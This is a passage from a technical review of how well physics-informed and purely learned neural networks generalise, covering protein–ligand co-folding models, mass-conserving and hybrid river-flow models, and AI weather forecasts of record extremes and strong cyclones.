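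The Oxford post explains why distance is hard for a standard transformer to learn. Transformers usually encode a position p with waves such as sin p and cos p, from which attention can compute cos(p₁ − p₂). For small gaps this is about 1 − (p₁ − p₂)²/2, so adding the terms for x, y and z gives roughly 3 − d²/2, where d is the distance. For two points 0.3 units apart, the sum is 2.955 whether the gap is along one axis or the diagonal. For points 3 units apart, it is 1.01 along an axis and −0.48 along the diagonal, so the sum depends on orientation as well as distance. The post's author expects transformers to learn the coarse shape of a protein, but thinks fine detail will probably still need specialised layers.

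By contrast, the leading open successors to AlphaFold 3 (Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix) reproduce its architecture, including the table of pairs and the triangle updates.

### Ligands in ruined pockets

Researchers call these programs co-folding models when they predict a protein and its ligand together. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether the predictions of AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom depend on the forces that hold a ligand in place.

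Masters and colleagues' main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues hold it in the binding pocket. They replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP, in three different ways. In a separate test, they kept the pocket unchanged and replaced ATP's negative phosphates with positively charged groups. As a check, they ran physics-based simulations that estimate how likely the ligand is to stay bound.

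| Change | Probability of staying bound | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | all found the binding position, with errors of 0.2 to 2.2 Å |
| Pocket residues replaced by glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | all kept ATP in place |
| Replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | two kept ATP entirely in the pocket, two moved it somewhat |
| Replaced by residues with dissimilar properties | 0% | all kept ATP in the pocket |
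| Phosphates replaced by positive groups | 0% | two moved the ligand partly out at the highest charge, two barely moved it |

The glycine test is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulated ATP often stayed bound because it could still touch the protein's backbone, so predicting that it stays isn't clearly a mistake. The other changes made binding essentially impossible, and several predictions for the altered pockets contained overlapping atoms.

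Masters and colleagues then altered the pockets of 285 complexes from a standard test set and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the model placed 78% of ligands correctly in the unaltered proteins. After the changes, it still put 42 to 52% of them in the original position. The simulations didn't cover these complexes, so some of the ligands might really have stayed in place.

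The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, blocking the bonds that hold it in its pocket, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which the researchers count as the expected response. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group had an 81% probability of staying bound, so Chai-1 probably moved it too early.

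The researchers attribute the failures to the network's inputs. When only a few residues change, a database search still finds the same related proteins and similar known structures, so most of the network's input stays the same. The training data may also contribute. Structures of complexes show ligands that did bind, so the data contain few examples of ligands that don't. The model also has to place the ligand somewhere, even if it doesn't bind.

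### Accuracy falls with unfamiliarity

A model could fail on artificially altered pockets but still work well on natural proteins. *Runs N' Poses*, a benchmark by Peter Škrinjar and colleagues, measures how accuracy on real complexes depends on their similarity to the training data. It uses 2,600 high-resolution complexes published after the models' training cutoff of September 2021. A score from 0 to 100 measures how closely the ligand's pose and the pocket resemble those of the most similar training example.

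The developers tested AlphaFold 3, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. *Co-Folding Models*, an article in the trade magazine IPT, reports that accuracy fell almost linearly as similarity to the training data decreased, to about 20% for the most novel ligand poses. An average over all the complexes would hide this, because 477 of the 2,073 complexes in the public test set score above 80 for similarity and only 76 score below 20. PoseBusters, where AlphaFold 3 scored 80.5%, doesn't exclude proteins that resemble the training data.

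Masters and colleagues repeated the pocket changes on MEK1, a protein complex absent from the training data, and three of the four models again kept the ligand in place. The complex has a similarity score of 46, so it was still not very different from the training data.

Later models have the same weakness. Pat Walters, in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, looked at the results of two of them, Pearl and OpenFold3-preview. Both did well on several benchmarks but struggled with the *Runs N' Poses* complexes least like their training data.

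Predicting where new ligands bind to a single protein can be easier. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on a coronavirus protein, using structures determined after the models' training cutoffs. Each model placed more than half of the ligands within 2 Å, but the models failed to predict common changes in the protein's shape that accompany binding. Reviewers of the study for the journal eLife point out that a ligand's position could be right even when the protein's shape was wrong. If the models worked out the ligand's position from its contacts with the protein, an error in the protein's shape should often cause an error in the ligand's position.

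### Missing symmetry and missing chemistry

Built-in rotation symmetry could not have ruled out any of these errors, because none of them depends on orientation. After any rotation, a wrong-handed molecule is still wrong-handed, two overlapping chains still overlap, and ATP is still in a pocket that has no room for it.

Built-in symmetry isn't enough to prevent these failures. RoseTTAFold All-Atom updates its coordinates with a rotation-equivariant network, but it still placed ATP in the pocket in all three altered versions of CDK2. Pearl restored equivariance to the diffusion stage, yet it is one of the models that perform poorly on unfamiliar complexes. Both differ from AlphaFold 3 in other ways, so comparing them with it doesn't show how much symmetry adds to accuracy.

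AlphaFold 3 also dropped other structure, some of which is more relevant. AlphaFold 2 treated each residue's backbone as a rigid body and described its side chain by angles, which restricted the local geometry of amino acids. Training penalties discouraged impossible bonds and overlaps. But even AlphaFold 2 left the bonds between neighbouring residues unconstrained, and often broke them as it moved the residues. A final step adjusted the atoms with a conventional physics-based energy function. Jumper and colleagues found that this removed the violations without making the predicted shapes more accurate. Similarly, the density layer for Lake Mendota removed inversions but didn't reduce the error of the averaged forecast.

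Neither version of AlphaFold has the physical rules needed for the altered pockets built into its architecture, such as that like charges repel, or that a ligand leaves a pocket when the bound state has a higher free energy than the unbound one. Masters and colleagues recommend building electrostatic forces and repulsion between atoms into future models. A repulsion term would penalise overlapping atoms, but it might only shift the ligand slightly within the same pocket. To predict that the ligand leaves, a model has to compare the bound and unbound states, including the surrounding water. The simulations used as a check do this by following the ligand in and out of the pocket many times, which takes far more computation than a single prediction.

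## River flow: conserving water and learning the parameters of a hydrological model

The physical rules that AlphaFold 3 lacks are hard to build into a network. The basic rule of hydrology is simpler, because it says only that water entering a river basin either stays there or leaves. Hydrologists have built this rule into neural networks by making memory cells act as water tanks, or by using a network to set the parameters of a conventional model of the basin.

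### Predicting a river's flow from the weather

A river basin, or catchment, is the land that drains to one point on a river. A rainfall-runoff model predicts the flow at that point from the weather over the basin. Hydrologists divide the flow by the basin's area and express it in millimetres per day, as they do rainfall. The model must account for weather from months earlier, because snow that falls in December may not reach the river until May.

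Conventional "conceptual" models represent a basin as a few connected buckets for snow, soil water and groundwater. Formulas with adjustable parameters determine how fast each bucket drains. Hydrologists usually calibrate these parameters for one basin at a time, using records of its past flow.

The standard neural network for the task is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries a list of cell states c from day to day. Each cell follows

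c_t = f·c_{t−1} + i·g

h_t = o·tanh(c_t)

The network computes f, i, o and g from the day's inputs and the previous day's outputs h. The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. A cell keeps its previous value when f is near 1 and loses it when f is near 0. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the outputs h plus a constant. The cells have no physical units, and nothing makes the predicted flow consistent with the amount of rain.

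Later studies largely follow the training procedure of *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019), in which a single LSTM is trained on hundreds of basins at once. The inputs are a year of daily rain, temperature, sunlight and humidity, and 27 fixed properties of the basin, such as soil, vegetation and climate. The data usually come from CAMELS, a collection of 671 American basins with largely natural flow. Many studies use 531 of them.

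The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(predicted − observed)² / Σ(observed − average)²

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average flow scores 0. Studies normally report the median over all basins.

### Memory cells as water tanks

Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, changed the LSTM so that its cells hold millimetres of water. Rain x is the only input that adds to the cells. The other inputs control where the water goes:

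m_t = R·c_{t−1} + i·x_t

h_t = o·m_t

c_t = (1 − o)·m_t

The entries of i add up to 1, so all the rain is divided among the cells. Each column of the matrix R also adds up to 1, so R can move water between cells but can't create or destroy any. A fraction o of each cell's water then flows out, and the rest stays.

Suppose two cells hold 30 and 10 mm of water, and 20 mm of rain falls. R moves a tenth of the first cell's water to the second, which leaves 27 and 13 mm. With i = (0.75, 0.25), the cells receive 15 and 5 mm of the rain and now hold 42 and 18 mm. With o = (0.5, 0.1), 21 and 1.8 mm flow out, and 21 and 16.2 mm remain. The initial 40 mm plus the 20 mm of rain equals the 22.8 mm of outflow plus the 37.2 mm still stored. This balance holds whatever the weights are, much as density could never decrease with depth in the lake-temperature network.

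Real basins also lose water to evaporation and deep groundwater, and the data don't include these losses. The network therefore has cells for water that never reaches the river, and the predicted flow excludes their output.

Hoedt and colleagues trained ten such networks on ten years of data from 447 basins and combined their predictions. The median NSE was 0.744, compared with 0.763 for ordinary LSTMs and 0.676 for the best conceptual model. On the highest 2% of flows, the mass-conserving network underestimated the volume by 14.7% and the LSTM by 15.7%, a statistically significant but small difference.

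They also ran an ablation on five basins, breaking conservation in one part of the network at a time. Accuracy fell most when R could create or destroy water. So conservation helped within this design, even though an ordinary LSTM without it had a higher NSE.

### When rain and river records disagree

Water is conserved in a river basin, but the measured inputs and outputs may not balance. Rain gauges miss some rain and snow, and groundwater can enter from outside the basin's mapped boundary. If the records show 500 mm of rain a year and 600 mm of river flow, a mass-conserving network will underpredict the flow by at least 100 mm a year over the long term, because it can't release more water than it receives. An ordinary LSTM can learn to predict 600 mm. Overestimated rainfall does less harm, because the mass-conserving network can send the surplus to cells that don't feed the river.

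The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that such errors might explain why LSTMs outperform conventional models, all of which conserve water. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two rainfall data sets, Daymet and NLDAS, which give different amounts of rain. It compared both networks with the Sacramento model, a conceptual model calibrated separately for each basin. The table also gives mutual information, which measures how much information a prediction contains about the observed flow.

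| Model | NSE, Daymet | NSE, NLDAS | Mutual information, Daymet | Mutual information, NLDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Sacramento | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that strict conservation seems to reduce accuracy, but accounts for only a small part of the gap between LSTMs and conceptual models. The NSE results support this, since conservation accounts for 0.01 of the 0.12 gap with Daymet and none of the gap with NLDAS. But its share of the gap in mutual information is not so small, at 0.03 of 0.07 and 0.02 of 0.05 respectively. These are upper estimates, because the two networks also differ in other ways.

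Daymet probably overstates rainfall in the eastern United States, where the Sacramento model predicted far too much flow. Both networks learned to correct for this error. The LSTM did better with Daymet than with NLDAS, so Daymet contained more useful information for a model that could make the correction.

The conservation constraint can also be relaxed where it does harm. Wang and Gupta (2024), in *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations*, argue that water may balance in each part of a model even when the records for the whole basin don't balance. In their earlier work, a small mass-conserving model predicted low flow better when a gate let it gain or lose water.

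### A network that sets the parameters of a bucket model

Conservation alone does little to determine how water moves through a basin. In *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling*, Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) add constraints on hydrological processes to a mass-conserving network. Differentiable hydrological models instead start from a conceptual model, keep its equations and use a neural network to set its parameters. This makes them hybrid models, like some recent models of the atmosphere.

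"Differentiable" means that a computer can calculate how a small change in any parameter would change the predicted flow. Training can then pass the error in that prediction back through the equations to adjust the network's weights.

Take a single bucket that holds 50 mm of water and releases a fraction k of its contents each day. The network reads the basin's properties and returns a number z between 0 and 1. A fixed rule converts z to k = 0.5·z, which keeps k in a plausible range. Suppose z = 0.2, so k = 0.1, and 10 mm of rain falls:

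- water available = 50 + 10 = 60 mm
- predicted flow = 0.1·60 = 6 mm
- water left in the bucket = 60 − 6 = 54 mm

If the gauge records 9 mm, the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. Its derivative with respect to k is 2·(6 − 9)·60 = −360, so raising k would reduce the error. Since k changes half as fast as z, the derivative with respect to z is −180. Training passes this derivative back into the network and adjusts the weights so that z rises for this basin and others like it.

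The next day's flow also depends on k, because k determines how much water is left behind. Without rain, that flow is k·(1 − k)·60 = 5.4 mm. Training therefore accounts for each parameter's effect on every later day. The flow record is enough to train the network, so k does not have to be measured.

Comparisons often use a version that Feng, Shen and colleagues published in 2022, built on HBV, a conceptual model with four buckets. An LSTM sets 13 parameters for each of 16 copies of HBV, and two of the 13 can change from day to day. The model averages the flow from the copies and spreads it over the following days using two more parameters, which brings the total set by the LSTM to 210.

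### Basins without gauges

Most rivers have no flow gauge, so nobody can calibrate a model to their past flow. Researchers test models for such rivers by training them on some basins and predicting the flow in others.

Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods*, report that their LSTM predicted river flow more accurately in basins it had never trained on than leading conventional models did in basins they were calibrated on. The network takes fixed basin properties as inputs, which let it apply what it has learned from similar basins.

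Hybrid models share this ability, because their network also learns from many basins. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in which the hybrid models of Feng and colleagues rivalled LSTMs when individual basins were missing from the training data, and did better when a whole region was missing. The regional test is harder, because the model can't learn from neighbouring basins. In a later study by Feng's group, LSTMs had a slight advantage in cold and polar climates.

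### Floods larger than any in training

An LSTM has an upper limit on the flow it can predict. The prediction is a weighted sum of the cells' outputs plus a constant, and each output h lies between −1 and 1. If a network has 128 cells, each with a weight of 0.5 mm a day, and the constant is zero, the predicted flow can't exceed 64 mm a day however hard it rains. A bucket that releases a fixed fraction of its contents has no such limit, and neither does the mass-conserving LSTM.

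Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, trained models only on years without a large flood and tested them on years with one. They defined a large flood as one that exceeded the five-year flood, the level that a river's highest flow of the year has a one-in-five chance of exceeding. Both networks predicted these floods better than the Sacramento model did, but the mass-conserving network was less accurate than the ordinary LSTM. The researchers had expected conservation to help with unfamiliar amounts of rain.

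Frame and colleagues (2023) reported in a corrigendum that a wrong date in the code had split the years incorrectly. In the corrected results, the errors of both networks and the Sacramento model grew similarly as floods became rarer. The US National Water Model, the government's flow-prediction system, did best on floods expected less than once in 25 years. However, its developers had calibrated it without excluding years with large floods, so the comparison isn't fair. The corrected test offers little evidence that conserving water either helps or does particular harm in extreme floods.

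Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, repeated the test with a hybrid model on 531 basins. They trained on 9,489 basin-years in which flow never exceeded the five-year flood, and tested on 3,429 in which it did. Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone.

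For floods expected less than once in 25 years, the LSTM and the hybrid had similar errors. In comparisons of median error across three classes of these floods and several random starting points, the hybrid did better in seven, the LSTM did better in three, and four were tied. The random starting point affected the errors more than the choice of model did. The hybrid produced higher peaks, which is consistent with the ceiling on the LSTM. The test years lie among the training years, so the experiment tests prediction of unfamiliar flood sizes but not of a later period.

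### Hourly floods across the United States

*Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, September 2026) presents a hybrid model that simulates hourly flow in more than 800,000 stretches of river. It runs an HBV model for each small area of land and uses flood-wave equations to calculate how the water moves downstream. Neural networks set the parameters of both parts. The researchers trained the model on data from 1991 to 2003 and tested it on data from 2009 to 2018.

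At 2,831 gauges, the hybrid had a median NSE of 0.683, compared with 0.461 for the National Water Model and 0.359 for LSTM-TRoute, an operational system that combines LSTMs with river equations. Yang and colleagues also tested the models on floods of a size expected at most once in 50 years. They counted a flood as captured if the model predicted the peak's size to within 20% and its timing to within three hours. The hybrid captured 33% more of these floods than the National Water Model and 159% more than LSTM-TRoute.

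The 159% is little evidence about LSTMs in general, because LSTM-TRoute is a weak baseline. The next table compares the models on 492 CAMELS basins, for which Yang and colleagues also had results from two research LSTMs. They trained separate versions of the hybrids on these basins alone. The biases are median absolute errors in the volume of the highest 2% and lowest 30% of flows.

| Model | NSE | High-flow bias | Low-flow bias |
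|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.710 | 13.4% | 51.4% |
| Hybrid without fast-runoff equations | 0.706 | 14.0% | 50.2% |
| MTS-LSTM (research) | 0.726 | 16.8% | 37.6% |
| MF-LSTM (research) | 0.716 | 15.4% | not given |
| LSTM-TRoute (operational) | 0.457 | 37.9% | 66.7% |
| National Water Model | 0.545 | 17.1% | 43.2% |

The research LSTMs matched the hybrid overall, and MTS-LSTM was better at low flows. The hybrid did better on rare floods. For floods expected less than once in a century, MTS-LSTM's error in peak height was 59%, and the hybrid's was about a third lower. The hybrid's typical timing error was 3 hours, compared with 5.5 hours for MTS-LSTM.

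Some of this advantage may come from better weather data. The hybrid used a newer data set than the research LSTMs, and in Frame and colleagues' 2023 experiment, switching the rainfall data alone changed the LSTM's NSE by 0.03, more than the differences between the hybrid and the research LSTMs here. Yang and colleagues tested the hybrid only at gauges it had trained on, so its accuracy on the ungauged rivers it covers is unknown.

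Shen and the hybrid's other developers ran this comparison, and several developers of hydrological LSTMs took part in Acuña Espinoza and colleagues' study. Each group found its own kind of model competitive or better, so a test by a third group, with the same weather data for every model, would be more convincing.

### Training on a cool period and testing on a warm one

Bohl and colleagues studied how warming affects model performance in 918 catchments in and around the Alps. They trained an LSTM, a hybrid model and HBV on data from 1960 to 1990, then tested them on the warmer years from 2000 to 2023. The table gives the ranges they report.

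| Model | Median NSE | Change in NSE from cool to warm period |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.74 to 0.79 | −0.05 to −0.04 |
| Hybrid | 0.68 to 0.71 | −0.03 to 0 |
| HBV | 0.53 to 0.56 | −0.03 to −0.02 |

*Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions* uses "generalize better" to mean that accuracy changes less between the periods, not that it is higher in the warm one. The LSTM's lowest score is still above the hybrid's highest. In a comment on the paper's open review, Sacha Ruzzante asked how to define "generalizability".

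The predicted trends are stronger evidence for the hybrid. Observed average flow fell by 4.6 to 9.4% between the periods, but the LSTM predicted a fall of 8.5 to 12.6% and also exaggerated the decline in high flows. The hybrid and HBV agreed well with the observed changes. The LSTM is therefore the better choice for predicting daily flow accurately in a slightly warmer climate, but the hybrid is better for estimating how much warming will change the flow.

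An LSTM can link higher temperatures directly to lower flow without accounting for where the water goes. In a bucket model, water that doesn't reach the river has to evaporate or stay in storage. Bohl and colleagues cite earlier studies in which LSTMs responded to warming in the opposite direction from what hydrologists expect, and the direction depended on the training set and settings.

The hybrid's equations didn't help much in catchments where snow dominates, where all three models lost similar amounts of accuracy. HBV calculates snowmelt in proportion to how far the temperature is above a threshold, which may be too simple when the climate changes.

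### Right flow from wrong equations

A network that controls a hydrological model's parameters can hide errors in the model's equations. Suppose a basin's true daily flow is 0.002·S², where S is the water stored in millimetres. The flow is 5 mm when S = 50 and 20 mm when S = 100. A bucket model that releases a fixed fraction k of its water each day can't match both flows. But if the network can change k from day to day, it can match both exactly by setting k to 0.1 when S = 50 and 0.2 when S = 100, even though the model's equation is wrong.

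The parameter k no longer describes a property of the basin, because it compensates for the missing square. The model may also fail outside its training range. At S = 150 the right value is k = 0.3, and the network has to extrapolate to find it, just as an unconstrained network would. In a 2024 study, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues warned of such compensation and also found that hybrids can match LSTMs while remaining partly interpretable. They add that names such as "baseflow" or "snow" only associate a bucket with a process, since HBV greatly simplifies the physics.

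A model can have this problem and still predict flow accurately, so researchers compare its internal quantities with other data. Bohl and colleagues, for example, checked the snow in their hybrid and HBV models against separate estimates of the water held in snow in Switzerland and Austria. Hoedt and colleagues similarly checked the mass-conserving LSTM. In one basin, the combined water in four of its cells closely followed the snow in an established snow model (a correlation of at least 0.91), although the network wasn't trained on snow data. But these cells were selected because each correlated with the snow, which explains some of the agreement.

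The parameters themselves can also be physically plausible or implausible. Yang and colleagues' networks estimated rougher river channels in the mountains than in the lowlands, as expected. The researchers say such patterns support the physical meaning of the parameters but don't directly validate it.

Another check is to change the equations and retrain the network. Yang and colleagues removed the equations for fast runoff, which includes rain that falls too quickly to soak into the ground. The NSE hardly changed, but errors in flood peaks increased, especially in small, dry basins. The network had compensated for the missing process in ordinary conditions but not in floods. A deliberately wrong bucket model can also replace the hybrid's equations as a scrambled control.

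Better equations might also reduce the need for a network. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) reports that a purely process-based model matches the accuracy of deep learning on three continents.

*HydroTuring* (2026) offers a more general check, with 37 tests of whether a model's response to artificial weather obeys the conservation of mass, energy and momentum. A flood-forecasting LSTM passed five and failed six, although it ran on partly made-up inputs and outside its full forecasting system. The other 26 tests didn't apply, because they need quantities such as storage or evaporation and the LSTM predicts only flow. A hybrid model also calculates storage and evaporation, so researchers can check those for errors too.

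## Weather and climate: forecasting conditions outside the record

The hybrid river models reproduced the observed effect of warming on flow more closely than LSTMs did. Atmospheric models allow a wider test of built-in physics, because they range from full physical simulations to networks that contain almost no physics.

### Simulations, learned models and hybrids

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves the equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air in small time steps. It can't resolve anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud, so it estimates the effects of smaller processes with approximate formulas called parameterisations. These serve the same purpose as closures in turbulence models. The usual benchmark comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces a detailed single forecast called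 HRES and an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The share of these 50 forecasts that predict an event is an estimate of its probability.

Learned weather models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are neural networks trained on past weather, usually on ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physical model. The network takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later. Repeating this step produces a forecast for several days within minutes on one graphics processor. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that none of these three models enforces an energy balance or any other physical law. They still depend on physics indirectly, because physical models help to produce their training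 data and starting conditions, as Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*.

A hybrid atmospheric model keeps the equations for large-scale motion and uses a network for some or all of the parameterisations.

### Ordinary weather and hurricane tracks

In ordinary conditions, the best learned ensembles now beat ECMWF's. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared three-day forecasts of temperature over land in 2022. Its main score, the CRPS, measures how far the whole range of forecast outcomes lies from what happened. Compared with ECMWF's ensemble, the score was 25% lower for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and 17% lower for the older learned model GenCast.

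Hurricanes are a harder test. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a model Google DeepMind developed with staff of the US National Hurricane Center and other institutions. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were wrong by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble and 335 km for GenCast. ECMWF's error reaches 230 km after about 3.75 days, so WeatherNext Cyclones gives about 30 hours more warning at the same accuracy. The comparison does not include the Hurricane Center's official forecasts, which it issues after weighing several models.

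A storm's track depends mainly on large-scale winds, which a coarse grid represents well. Its strongest winds occur in a small area and are smoothed out in data with grid cells 28 km wide, so networks trained only on such data predict storms that are too weak. WeatherNext Cyclones was also trained on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. It predicted maximum wind speeds more accurately than HAFS, a physical model that simulates hurricanes in much finer detail.

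Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that a related network trained without the cyclone records gave better probabilities for a storm's location than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. However, it still underestimated peak winds. The weak winds therefore seem to come at least partly from the training data, and better data can correct them without added physics.

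### Heat, cold and wind records

Zhang and colleagues tested forecasts of weather more extreme than any in the training data. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. The 2020 data alone contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can count many times because it covers many cells.

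Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lower error at nearly all lead times, and the gap was largest in short-range forecasts. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the heat and cold records would be. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record. Zhang and colleagues infer that the networks behave as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme training values, while physical equations have no such cap.

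All these networks issue a single forecast, but the researchers suspect that learned ensembles will have the same limitation, according to *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026), a news report on the study.

### Why a good average forecast underestimates records

A network that produces a single forecast learns to minimise squared error, so it predicts the average of the possible outcomes. This average underestimates extremes even if the network has learned the physics perfectly.

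Suppose the temperature at some place departs from normal by x, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C. A physical model returns x + e, where e is an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Its mean squared error is 1. Multiplying its output by 0.8 gives the lowest achievable error:

0.2²·2² + 0.8²·1² = 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8

On days when x is 6 °C, the physical model's mean squared error is still 1, but the adjusted forecast is 1.2 °C too low on average, and its mean squared error is 1.2² + 0.64 = 2.08. On days when x is 8 °C, it is 1.6 °C too low. The adjusted forecast is better overall but worse on extreme days, and its bias grows in proportion to x. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, but here it is not caused by a failure to extrapolate.

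Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, make this objection, as do Wessel and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of it and made two further comparisons. HRES still did better on cases where both forecasts exceeded the record, and at separating records from non-records after they shifted every forecast up or down by a multiple of its usual spread.

However, the main comparison scored the learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's own estimate of the current weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, the ranking depended on the reference. All three learned models had lower errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest error against ECMWF's estimate. For observed wind records, HRES predicted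 the intensity better than the learned models with either reference.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) avoids the problem of muted forecasts by statistically recalibrating every model in the same way before scoring it. After this recalibration, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record-breaking levels.

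### Learned ensembles on unprecedented heat

An ensemble doesn't have to predict the average, because its members can spread over the possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues tested how well two learned ensembles forecast land temperatures in 2022 that exceeded the local maximum for 1979–2017. The table also includes ECMWF's ensemble after a standard statistical correction. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the temperature exceeds that maximum and 0 otherwise. The second and fourth columns are for three-day forecasts.

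| Ensemble | Reduction in Brier score for records | Records hotter than every member | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | baseline | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The physical ensemble missed far more records than either learned ensemble. But the statistical correction removed most of that gap, so a bias and an overly narrow spread, which forecasters routinely correct, caused much of it. Some of these records may also not have been new to WeatherNext 2, because, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version behind the public 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021.

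Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore used records from 1979 to 2021 and tested four learned ensembles. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34% lower than ECMWF's ensemble on a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the heat record. When the threshold was raised above the record by twice the year-to-year standard deviation of the local maximum for that calendar month, the advantage grew to between 55 and 62%. The learned ensembles' results were also mostly better than ECMWF's for cold, but mixed for wind.

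These scores include days without a record, on which a forecast does well by giving a record a low probability. Such days accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain at the heat-record threshold, so the large gains are mostly evidence of fewer false alarms. On days when a heat record was broken, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than ECMWF's, and 18% worse for the 28 cases beyond the more extreme threshold. This doesn't show that the physical ensemble is better, because judging only those days favours models that forecast extremes too often. For extreme cold, by contrast, WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the error on the events themselves.

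The studies show that learned models can sometimes forecast conditions beyond local records. They are weaker evidence of extrapolation beyond the training data, because these networks train on the whole globe, and a temperature that is new in one place may be common elsewhere.

### Withholding the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed events from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, to control which events it learned from. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The training data covered 1979 to 2015.

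The stronger a cyclone, the lower the air pressure at its centre. The researchers removed from the training data every moment when the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This took out a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. As a control, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa.

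For Hurricane Lee in 2023, a typical case, almost all forecasts from the full and control networks reached Category 5, about a day late. Forecasts from networks that had never seen a strong cyclone stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Across the 20 storms, these networks predicted that a weak storm would deepen for about a day and then nearly stop deepening. If the forecast began after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, they predicted that it would weaken. They forecast global weather and cyclone tracks as well as the other networks did, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

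Every network had the same architecture and loss, so the tendency of average forecasts to underestimate extremes can't explain this difference. Low pressure itself was not new to the networks either, because the training data still included winter storms outside the tropics, where pressure often falls below 988 hPa. These storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

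Learning did transfer between oceans. When the researchers removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the networks predicted intensification of every tested storm in that ocean, and many forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For three of 13 Pacific storms, these networks did about as well as networks trained on everything. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, which may be a similar case. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted the rainfall well, possibly because it resembled past extremes in other regions.

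Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a law of cyclone physics, in which the pressure force towards the centre balances the forces from the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance whether the networks had been trained on the full data or without strong cyclones. Breaking it therefore can't by itself explain why only the networks trained without strong cyclones failed to predict them, and enforcing it might not have been enough to fix that failure.

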